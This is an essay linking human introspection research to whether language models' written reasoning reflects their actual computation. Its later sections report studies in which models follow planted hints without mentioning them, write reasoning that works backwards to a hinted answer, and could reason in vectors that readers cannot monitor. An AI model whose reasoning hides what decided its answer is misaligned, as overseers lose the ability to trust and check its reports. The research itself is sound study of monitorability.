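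Critics soon objected that they had never defined the mental processes people supposedly can't report, and that some of their statistical tests were unsuitable. One reanalysis of the job applicant study found evidence that the women did know something about how they had judged. The design also makes such knowledge hard to detect. Each correlation compares only five averages, one for each feature of the file. Because each woman read only one version, nobody could tell how much the spilled coffee had affected any one of them. A woman who truthfully said it hadn't affected her would count as mistaken if it had affected the others.

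*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a more basic objection to how people have used the stockings experiment, arguing that philosophers and psychologists have confused making a decision with what causes someone to make it. A shopper might know that she compared the pairs, hesitated and settled on the last one, without knowing that its position had influenced her. She would need an experiment to find that out, just as she would to find out whether coffee makes her irritable. This seems right, and it greatly reduces what the experiment can show about introspection. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson himself conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

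Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, used a design that avoids the problem with averages. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. The options differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen and traffic for the homes. Participants then rated how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers used each person's choices to work out how much weight that person had given each feature, and compared those weights with the person's ratings.

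The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes based their choice on a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the two correlations for homes only to 0.75 and 0.82. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their average guess was 0.44. People were worse at describing *how* they had combined the features. Between a third and a half correctly identified which shortcuts they had or hadn't used.

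Other volunteers then studied a chooser's decisions and tried to work out what had mattered to that person, with a bonus for accuracy. Their average correlations were only about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. This counts directly against Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people know no more about what influences their choices than an observer does. But Morris and colleagues had listed every feature for the participants and told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, so the participants didn't have to notice for themselves an influence like the order of the stockings.

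Some of the same researchers have since tested less obvious influences. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* (Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues, 2025), 727 people did tasks designed to produce 11 well-known biases, such as rating someone more highly on everything because of one attractive quality. Afterwards they said whether each bias had affected them. The correlations between their reports and the actual effects were between 0.3 and 0.45, so they knew something about their biases but missed a good deal.

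A student thesis by Farber (2026) is less encouraging. It reports that only 12.9 per cent of 471 people correctly named the feature that most influenced their food choices. Random guessing among the nine features would be right about 11 per cent of the time. But each person made only 27 choices, which is very few for estimating the importance of nine features, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been errors in the estimates.

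### The shovel and the chicken shed

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the band of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, what a patient sees to the left of centre reaches only the right hemisphere, and what she sees to the right reaches only the left, which controls speech in most people. Each hemisphere also controls the fingers of the opposite hand.

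In *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes a test that he and Joseph LeDoux gave to a patient of this kind. They showed a snow scene to the right hemisphere and a bird's foot to the left, then asked the patient to point to related pictures. The left hand pointed to a shovel, which matched the snow, and the right hand pointed to a chicken, which matched the foot. When they asked why the left hand was pointing to the shovel, the patient replied at once that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

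The left hemisphere had seen no snow, so it had no information about why the left hand had chosen the shovel. Gazzaniga calls the ability to produce such explanations "the interpreter", and believes that it works in everyone's left hemisphere all the time. In another experiment, people guessed whether a light would come on at the top or the bottom of a screen. It came on at the top 80 per cent of the time, in random order. People could have matched that score by always guessing "top", but they kept looking for a pattern and were right only 68 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked the left hemisphere of split-brain patients why it was trying to work out the sequence, it always came up with a theory.

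Unlike the stockings, the shovel looks like a counterexample to the identity thesis, but a defender of the thesis has a reply. Matching a shovel to snow looks like thinking, and the patient explained the choice falsely but, apparently, sincerely. The defender can say that the patient's right hemisphere did the thinking while the left did the talking. If so, the false explanation is more like a guess about someone else's thought than a misdescription of one's own.

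The defender still has to explain how the right hemisphere chose the shovel. According to Gazzaniga, most people's right hemispheres can't handle even rudimentary language, although those of his first patients could match words to pictures. If this patient's right hemisphere had no words, its choice is evidence against the view that people think only in natural language. Ayer could reply that the hemisphere used a picture of someone clearing snow as a symbol, and the experiment doesn't rule this out. Other people's explanations may also not work like this patient's. In an undamaged brain, the talking hemisphere usually has access to what the other one has seen, so it has less need to guess.

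### Defending a choice nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to find out whether ordinary people do anything similar. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the person to explain the choice. In three of these cases, he secretly handed over the other photograph.

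People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent) straight away. Even counting those they mentioned in an interview at the end, they detected no more than 26 per cent. They did somewhat better when they could look for as long as they liked, but no better when the two faces were very different.

Those who missed a swap explained a choice they hadn't made. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found no difference between those and explanations of real choices in how emotional, detailed or certain they were. Some people must have been confabulating, because they mentioned something that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others must have been remembering their real choice, like someone who said she had picked a woman for her smile while holding a picture of the other woman, who looked solemn. Johansson told the British Psychological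 Society's research digest that the later interviews had ruled out, as the explanation, that people had noticed the swap and were too polite to mention it.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many people had cited but nobody had turned into a research programme. The method's main advantage is that it can identify a single mistake by a single person. The stocking experiment showed only that position had influenced the group, and a particular shopper who praised the right-hand pair might have chosen it anyway.

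In their first paper, Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is normal and that truthful explanations are what need defending. The ratings don't justify that conclusion, because confabulated explanations could look just like truthful ones without being the norm. When nobody has swapped the photographs, a person who describes the face in front of her is at least describing the one she chose.

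Suppose a man looking at two photographs judges the blonde woman more attractive, but five seconds later, after the photographs have been swapped, sincerely says he preferred the dark-haired one. If his earlier thought was a silent sentence, such as "The blonde one", he misremembered what he said to himself, which the identity thesis allows. If it was a readiness to speak frankly, a defender of the thesis has to specify the time at which he was ready, because he would have pointed to the blonde before the swap and was just as frank afterwards, with a different photograph in his hand. His later words are therefore poor evidence of his earlier thought, even though he was hiding nothing.

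### Correct ideas in children's gestures

Children sometimes express one idea in speech and another with their hands at the same time. The American psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow has studied this since the 1980s. In studies she began with Michelle Perry and Breckinridge Church, children of nine or ten tried to solve problems like 6 + 3 + 4 = __ + 4 and then explained their solutions. The correct answer is 9, but many children add the numbers on the left and write 13.

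A child who has written 13 may say, "I added the six, the three and the four," while putting two fingers under the 6 and the 3, the two numbers she needed to add to get the right answer. Children whose gestures often differed from their speech in this way were more likely than others to learn from a lesson on such problems. Church and Goldin-Meadow had found the same with younger children, who said that a tall glass held more water than a wide dish because it was taller, while their hands showed how wide each was.

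This case is a bigger problem for the frank-speech view than any of the cases of confabulation. The child isn't lying, and she may well be right that she got 13 by adding all three numbers. But she also seems to have an idea that would lead to 9, and she doesn't mention it even when she explains her answer frankly.

The gestures seem to reflect the children's own ideas, not just the researchers' interpretation. Two fingers can rest under two numbers by accident, but that wouldn't explain why children who make such gestures learn more easily. In a later study, Goldin-Meadow and two colleagues asked children to judge possible answers to problems of this kind. The children were more willing to accept an answer if it came from a method they had expressed only in gesture than if it came from one they had not expressed at all, so they could use the idea without gesturing.

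Followers of Ayer and Watson can reply, more easily than Sellars could, that the child is thinking with her fingers, because Ayer counted any symbol and Watson allowed a shrug to take the place of a word. This explains the gesture, but to explain why she later accepts 9 on paper, they would have to say that she silently repeats the gesture, or uses some other symbol, when she sees the answer. Alternatively, she may have only a vague sense that the 6 and the 3 belong together, which she couldn't yet state as something true or false. In that case her gesture may come before the thought and help her to form it.

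### When thinking aloud works

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, tried to work out when people's reports about their thinking are reliable. They assumed that people can report what they are attending to and can remember some of it for a short time afterwards. They distinguished several kinds of report by how much extra work the speaker has to do.

The cashier who says "Seven and eight, fifteen" as she adds is only saying aloud words she would otherwise have said silently. Someone imagining how to get a sofa round a corner has to translate what she pictures into words, but doesn't have to find out anything new. A driver whose passenger asks her to call out every hazard has to keep checking whether what she sees counts as one. Someone asked why she did something may have to work out an answer, because she never attended to the cause. Ericsson and Simon explained Nisbett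 and Wilson's results by saying that the shoppers had never attended to the effect of position, so when asked about it, they had to infer an answer instead of remembering one.

Timing also matters, because a person who is asked "How did you do these?" after fifty sums has forgotten most of the steps and will probably describe a general method, perhaps one she learned at school. Ericsson and Simon recommended asking for specifics. Someone who says that she broke a problem into smaller ones may only be saying what sounds sensible, but she is much more likely to be remembering if she can immediately name the smaller problems and they fit the way she solved it. Hurlburt follows similar rules with his beeper, since he asks about a single recent moment and doesn't ask why.

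Thinking aloud would still be poor evidence of thought if it changed how people think. In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined the results of 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked during a task with people who did it silently. Those who simply thought aloud took longer, but were neither more nor less accurate. Those who had to describe or explain what they were doing did better than the silent group, which suggests that explaining changed their thinking. Ericsson was checking his own theory, but the studies came from many laboratories.

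These results are weak evidence that thinking is silent speech. That view would explain why thinking aloud makes little difference, but thinking aloud didn't affect accuracy on mainly visual tasks either, where people presumably had to put pictures into words. The meta-analysis shows that thinking aloud does little harm, but it doesn't show that people report all their thoughts, because a person can do a task equally well with and without talking while leaving out a great deal.

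An experiment published in 1931 by the American psychologist Norman Maier shows that someone can report a thought correctly and still be wrong about what caused it. People had to get hold of two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach both at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other. When people were stuck, Maier walked about the room and casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. But fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questions. Some had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be no help. All of these people said the twirling weight had helped them and the moving cord hadn't.

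One of Maier's subjects, a professor of psychology, said he had thought of swinging across a river and pictured monkeys swinging from trees, and that the idea had then appeared complete. Nisbett and Wilson, who retell the story, didn't doubt that he had pictured monkeys. They accepted that people know what they are attending to, feeling and intending far better than an observer does. The professor could probably have described the monkeys just as well if Maier had asked him to think aloud, but he couldn't report that he had pictured them because a cord had moved.

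Ayer could accept all this and say that the professor's thinking consisted of imagining the monkeys, and that the moving cord merely set it off, much as a smell may remind someone of a kitchen. But something in the professor's brain got him from a moving cord to a pendulum, which was the difficult part of the problem. Either this was thinking, in which case some of his thinking used no symbols that he knew of and he left it out of his report, or he solved the problem largely without thinking.

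## Whether a language model's written reasoning is its thinking

Nobody could look inside Maier's professor to see how he got from a moving cord to a pendulum. Researchers can do something like this with a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They can record the numbers the model computes, change some of them, and see what happens to its answer. Many recent models write several paragraphs of reasoning before they answer a question. This text, called the chain of thought, reads much like someone thinking aloud. According to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model.

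Three questions are easy to confuse here:

- Does the model use the text, so that a different text would have led to a different answer?
- Does the text report what decided the answer?
- Does the model do other processing that the text leaves out?

Words can be part of someone's thinking without showing all of it. When a cashier adds aloud, she uses the words "carry two" to work out the total, but her words leave out how she gets fifteen from seven and eight.

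### How a model writes

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. It produces each new token in the same way:

1. It converts every token of the text so far into a list of numbers.
2. It passes these lists through a series of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer brings in information from earlier tokens and then does further calculations at each position. The resulting numbers are the model's activations.
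3. From the top layer it calculates how probable each possible next token is.
4. It picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for every later one. If it writes "carry 2", it can use the 2 when it reaches the tens column, so the text can be part of the computation. But the model does billions of calculations for each token, and a reader sees only the resulting token. Later tokens can also draw on the activations at earlier positions, so some information is passed on without appearing in words.

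### Cutting short and altering the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model's answers depended on its written reasoning. They gave a large model of the time multiple-choice questions, cut off its reasoning after each sentence in turn, and asked for an answer each time. If the model gives the same answer with none of its reasoning as with all of it, the answer probably didn't depend on the reasoning. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions.

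They also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30 per cent of an invented people, the Huhulians, own a television, and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2 per cent of all Huhulians own at least four. When they changed 24 to 20 in the reasoning, the model calculated 6 per cent and chose a wrong answer, although the figure in the question was still 24.

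Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve the model's answers, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come just from having more tokens to compute with. Other researchers have since shown that a model can do some computation over meaningless filler tokens, so this result doesn't hold for every model. Rewording the reasoning did little harm to the answers, which suggests that the exact phrasing didn't contain a hidden code.

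Lanham and colleagues found that larger models often depended less on their written reasoning, but there is reason to expect that models will still need it for long problems as they improve. Within one pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A model with a few dozen layers therefore can't complete a calculation in one pass if it has a thousand steps that each depend on the one before. The activations at earlier tokens don't help, because each layer can read only what lower layers computed there. To send a result from the top layers back to the bottom for more work, the model has to write it down. Tomek Korbak and colleagues made this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), and concluded that sufficiently long serial tasks force such models to use text as working memory.

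In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) tested 25 models on a task of this kind. Four boxes contain the letters A to D, and the model has to carry out a list of swaps, writing the contents of every box after each one. Suppose the boxes hold A, B, C and D in order, and the first instruction is to swap boxes 1 and 2. The model should write B, A, C, D. Xin changes this line to C, A, B, D and lets the model continue. If the next instruction is to swap boxes 2 and 4, a model that relies on the altered line will write C, D, B, A, while one that ignores it will write B, D, C, A.

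The largest models, with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), followed the altered line through to the answer 97 to 100 per cent of the time. The smallest models in the same family did so only 16 to 18 per cent of the time, largely because they couldn't keep track of the boxes. But even when Xin counted only problems on which the model's own earlier steps had been right, larger models followed the change more often than smaller ones that could also do the task. When models had to answer without writing any steps, none did better than guessing on problems with four or more swaps.

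On this task, what the larger models write next depends on what the previous line contains, so they behave like the cashier rather than the boy who recites her words. However, 14 billion parameters is small by current standards, and a bigger model might manage more swaps without writing them down.

On easier tasks, altering a step often doesn't change the model's answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct reasoning by a model with nine billion parameters, put a mistake in one step, and made the model continue from there. The mistake led to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on grade-school maths, 22.3 per cent on exam questions about general knowledge, and 40.9 per cent on a set of harder puzzles. The kind of mistake wasn't the main reason for the difference. Changing numbers in harder arithmetic problems led to a wrong answer 64.5 per cent of the time.

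A model that reaches the right answer despite a mistake in its text may have ignored the text, or it may have corrected the mistake, as the cashier would if she heard herself say that seven and eight make sixteen. Jia and Mu had another language model sort these cases by whether the first model had silently bypassed the mistake or openly corrected it. The share of silent bypasses ranged from 4 to 89 per cent depending on how they worded the sorting instructions. We therefore know how often an altered step produced a wrong answer, but much less about whether the model ignored or corrected the mistake in the other cases.

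Researchers can also check this by reading a model's activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small programs that read information from activations, to predict a model's final answer. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probes identified the answer long before a reader of the text could. Stopping the model at that point cut the text by up to 80 per cent with little loss of accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, it cut the text by at most 30 per cent.

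So on easy questions, the model's answer was often settled before it wrote most of its reasoning. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning written after that point "performative". But they also found that changes of direction in the text, such as going back to correct a step, occurred almost entirely in responses where the probes' predictions also shifted sharply. Those passages seem to reflect a real change in the computation.

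### Reasoning in French or Swahili

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, found that it matters which language a model writes its reasoning in. It shouldn't matter if the text only reports a computation carried out in some language-neutral form. The researchers gave six models maths and science questions in 11 languages and told them which language to reason in. The models often used a different one. A 32-billion-parameter model told to reason in French nearly always wrote in English.

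The researchers then wrote the start of the reasoning themselves, using a phrase in the required language to say that the reasoning would be in that language. On questions from a mathematics competition, this raised the share of reasoning in the right language from 46 to 98 per cent, but the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 26 to 17 per cent.

The language the model reasoned in therefore affected what it could work out. But it had been trained on far more reasoning in English and Chinese than in Swahili, so it may have just been worse at writing a useful next step in Swahili, which doesn't mean that it "thinks in English". Someone who learned her multiplication tables in Welsh may similarly be slower at multiplying in English. On grade-school maths, where the model presumably needed less help from the text, it did no worse when it switched languages.

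Within a single pass, the language seems to matter less. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. They looked for features, patterns in the model's activations that tend to go with a particular idea. When they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same features for smallness and opposites became active each time. These activated a feature for largeness, and the model then produced the word for "large" in the language of the question.

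Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the features Haiku shares across languages point to a universal "language of thought". Fodor's hypothesis requires more than shared features, since he held that thoughts consist of symbols that combine according to rules. Haiku's shared features also connect more directly to English words than to words in other languages.

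### Hints that the reasoning doesn't mention

The stockings experiment compared what influenced shoppers with what they said had influenced them. Yanda Chen and colleagues did something similar with language models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Their test works like this:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question. Suppose it answers B.
2. Ask again, but add a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
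3. If the model now answers A, count this as an answer that the hint switched.
4. Among the switched answers, count those whose reasoning mentions the hint.

Suppose 120 out of 500 answers switch to the hinted option, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 30 of those 120. The score is 30 divided by 120, or 25 per cent. The other 380 answers don't count, because there is no sign that the hint decided them. Some of the 120 might have switched without the hint, since a model can answer the same question differently each time, and the researchers tried to correct for this.

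Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 39 per cent. So when a model switched its answer, its reasoning usually didn't mention the hint. When further training rewarded a model for using such hints, it used them more, but its reasoning usually mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

These percentages depend heavily on how the test is run. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tried similar hints on 12 models. The models switched their answers 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent, nearly twice its earlier score. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that he judged acknowledgements more generously, and that DeepSeek may have updated the model. Judging the same answers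 by another method raised the overall figure to 82.6 per cent.

Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. They acknowledged a hint 79 per cent of the time when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 36 per cent of the time when it was presented as the answer the model had given in an earlier conversation.

Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers for words connected with the hint, and found them in about 87 per cent of the reasoning but only 29 per cent of the answers. One OpenAI model's reasoning contained such words 93 per cent of the time, and its answers never did. This looks like the woman who silently says "ugly" and tells her friend only that the coat looks warm, though any short answer leaves out most of what came before it. A word search also can't distinguish reasoning that relies on the professor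 from reasoning that only mentions him.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. One test takes a case where the model switched its answer but its reasoning never mentions the hint, replaces all the reasoning with three dots, and asks for the answer again. If the answer changes, the model must have used the reasoning to some extent, but the reasoning may still fail to report what decided the answer. Similarly, a student who has seen the answer at the back of the book can write pages of real working that steer towards it without revealing that they looked.

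*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, treats written reasoning as a scratchpad that models use for hard problems, rather than as a story about how they solved them. It gives the example of a model that receives the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model falsely writes that the idea of multiplying 8 and 2 came from a dream, but it writes out the whole calculation, multiplying to get 16 and then adding 7 to get 23.

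METR gave models mathematics problems that they couldn't solve, along with clues of varying difficulty. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complicated to use without written reasoning. METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of working it out. Another model, given the reasoning but not the clue, correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that had used a clue and 96.2 per cent of those that hadn't. It did about as well when the clue was simple, perhaps because the reasoning then contained no real solution to the problem.

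In both results, the unusual prompt METR used to make the models rely on the clues may also have made them mention the clues more often. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported on internal representations that a model can put into words. In September OpenAI said that monitorability, or how well a reader can tell from a model's reasoning what it is doing, had fallen in its model GPT-6 Astra.

### Steps that never appear in the text

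When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answered "Austin" and wrote no reasoning. They found that features connected with Dallas had activated features connected with Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the corresponding California ones, the model wrote "Sacramento" instead. The computation therefore included a step about Texas, but the text never mentioned Texas, so by Leibniz's law the computation and the text are different things.

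The model can also prepare a word well before writing it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" became active before Haiku started the second line, which it then ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the line ended in "habit". Price had observed that what someone says in the middle of an explanation depends on much that she hasn't yet put into words, and in this case the researchers could identify one of the words the model hadn't yet written.

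Addition shows most clearly how the model's description of its work differs from what it does. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses at least two routes at once. One estimates the total from something like "about 36 plus about 60" and gets a number near 92. The other uses only the last digits to work out that the sum must end in 5, because 6 plus 9 does. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got this answer, Haiku wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

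According to Anthropic, the model learned to add in one way and to describe addition in another. It learned the description from people's explanations of the school method, but those explanations couldn't teach it to add in a single pass, so it developed its own method during training. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices in much the same way.

However, the model explained its method only after it had answered 95, so it couldn't have used that explanation to reach the answer. If it had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", those words would have been part of its input when it worked out the tens. The example shows that a model's account of its own method can be wrong, but it doesn't show that reasoning written before an answer has no effect on that answer.

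Another of Anthropic's examples does concern reasoning written before an answer. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Haiku's activations contained features for the square root of 64, as its written reasoning suggested. But on a problem that required the cosine of a large number, Haiku wrote that it had done a calculation, and the researchers found no trace of one. If they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

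Finding no trace of a cosine calculation is weaker evidence than finding the Texas features, which the researchers could suppress and replace. Lindsey and colleagues study a simplified copy of the model and report that their method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so they could have missed the calculation. Still, a sequence of words will usually leave something out when it describes a process whose parts run at the same time.

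### Reasoning in vectors

In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues trained a small model to carry its results forward without turning them into words. The model took the vector, or list of numbers, that it had computed at its top layer and fed it straight back in at the bottom. Normally a model has to pick one token at this point, but a vector can keep several possible next steps open. On a puzzle that required searching through many connections, their model did better than one that wrote out its reasoning, but it did worse on grade-school maths.

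A less drastic approach is to use one vector for each sentence. Meta's Large Concept Model predicts a vector for the next sentence and then converts it into words. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025) describe the "Thought Gestalt" model in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*. It writes one sentence at a time, summarises it in a vector, and uses up to 40 of these summaries as it writes the next. They estimated that GPT-2, a standard model from 2019, would need 5 to 8 per cent more text, or 33 to 42 per cent more parameters, to predict words as well as their model. They tested this only on very small models.

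Borazjanizadeh and McClelland call their vectors "thoughts", partly because people usually forget the exact words of a sentence but remember what it was about. The comparison to memory is reasonable, but the vectors are more like notes on what the model has already written than thoughts it is about to express. The model makes each vector only after it has written the sentence, and training shapes the vectors only by how well they help to predict later words.

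Hao's model is a better example of reasoning without words. If such reasoning became common, Korbak's argument would no longer apply, because a model could send results back to its lower layers without writing anything a person could read. Ayer might still call the vectors symbols, although they are neither words nor images. But he would have to show that the model uses each one to stand for something, as the cashier uses "two" for two tens. That seems hard for a vector that keeps several next steps open at once.

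### Whether any of this is thinking

Some researchers who study people with aphasia have warned against inferring thought from fluent text. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues, including Fedorenko, distinguished formal competence (knowing the rules and patterns of a language) from functional competence (using the language to do things in the world). Functional competence draws on abilities such as reasoning, knowing facts and understanding what other people think. They judged that the models of the time had largely mastered formal competence but were patchy at functional competence.

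That assessment of functional competence is out of date. Young's best model answered 89 per cent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly. The distinction is still useful, because writing grammatical English and answering such questions are different abilities, even if one model has both. But we can't use it to decide whether such a model is thinking.

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues argued in 2025 that people should stop describing chains of thought as thinking. Their group had trained small models to find routes through mazes by writing out a record of a search before giving the route. When the group instead trained models on records from other mazes, the models still found routes about as well. So text can help a model reach the right answer even if the steps it describes have nothing to do with the problem.

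This is a serious warning against taking a model's reasoning at face value. It doesn't apply equally to all reasoning, though, because in Xin's experiment the content of an altered line determined what the larger models wrote next. Anyone who reads that line as a statement about which letter is in which box can predict the answer. Kambhampati could accept this and still deny that the model is thinking, since changing a number in a spreadsheet also changes the total. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Levy and colleagues have proposed a description that leaves open whether the model is thinking. They treat a chain of thought as "externalized computational state", something like the contents of the spreadsheet's cells.

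The Australian philosopher David Chalmers is more open to the idea that language models could think. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), he considered the common objection that they can't understand what their words are about because they have no senses. He argued that a "pure thinker" with no senses could exist and might, for example, do mathematics. He concluded that a language model's lack of senses doesn't rule out its thinking, but he didn't claim that any existing model thinks.

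Ayer's requirement that symbols be connected with actual situations suggests a reason to disagree. A model trained only on text seems to be in the position of someone who knows no Finnish and has only a Finnish dictionary. Chalmers's example answers this objection well for numbers, which nobody sees or touches, but less clearly for ice. Many current models also learn from pictures, which gives them some connection between the word "ice" and how ice looks.

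In 2025 Chalmers proposed that researchers try "thought logging", or recording what a system believes, wants and supposes at each moment. A list of active features would not be enough. In the Dallas example, the Texas features might be part of a representation that Dallas is in Texas, which could be a thought because it is true or false. Or the model might merely associate Dallas with Texas, as it might associate "salt" with "pepper", and an association is neither true nor false. Replacing Texas with California changes the answer in either case. To tell the two apart, researchers could make the model represent Dallas as being in California and then ask various other questions, such as which governor its residents vote for and which ocean is nearest. If the answers all changed to fit, that would be better evidence that the model had represented a fact about Dallas.
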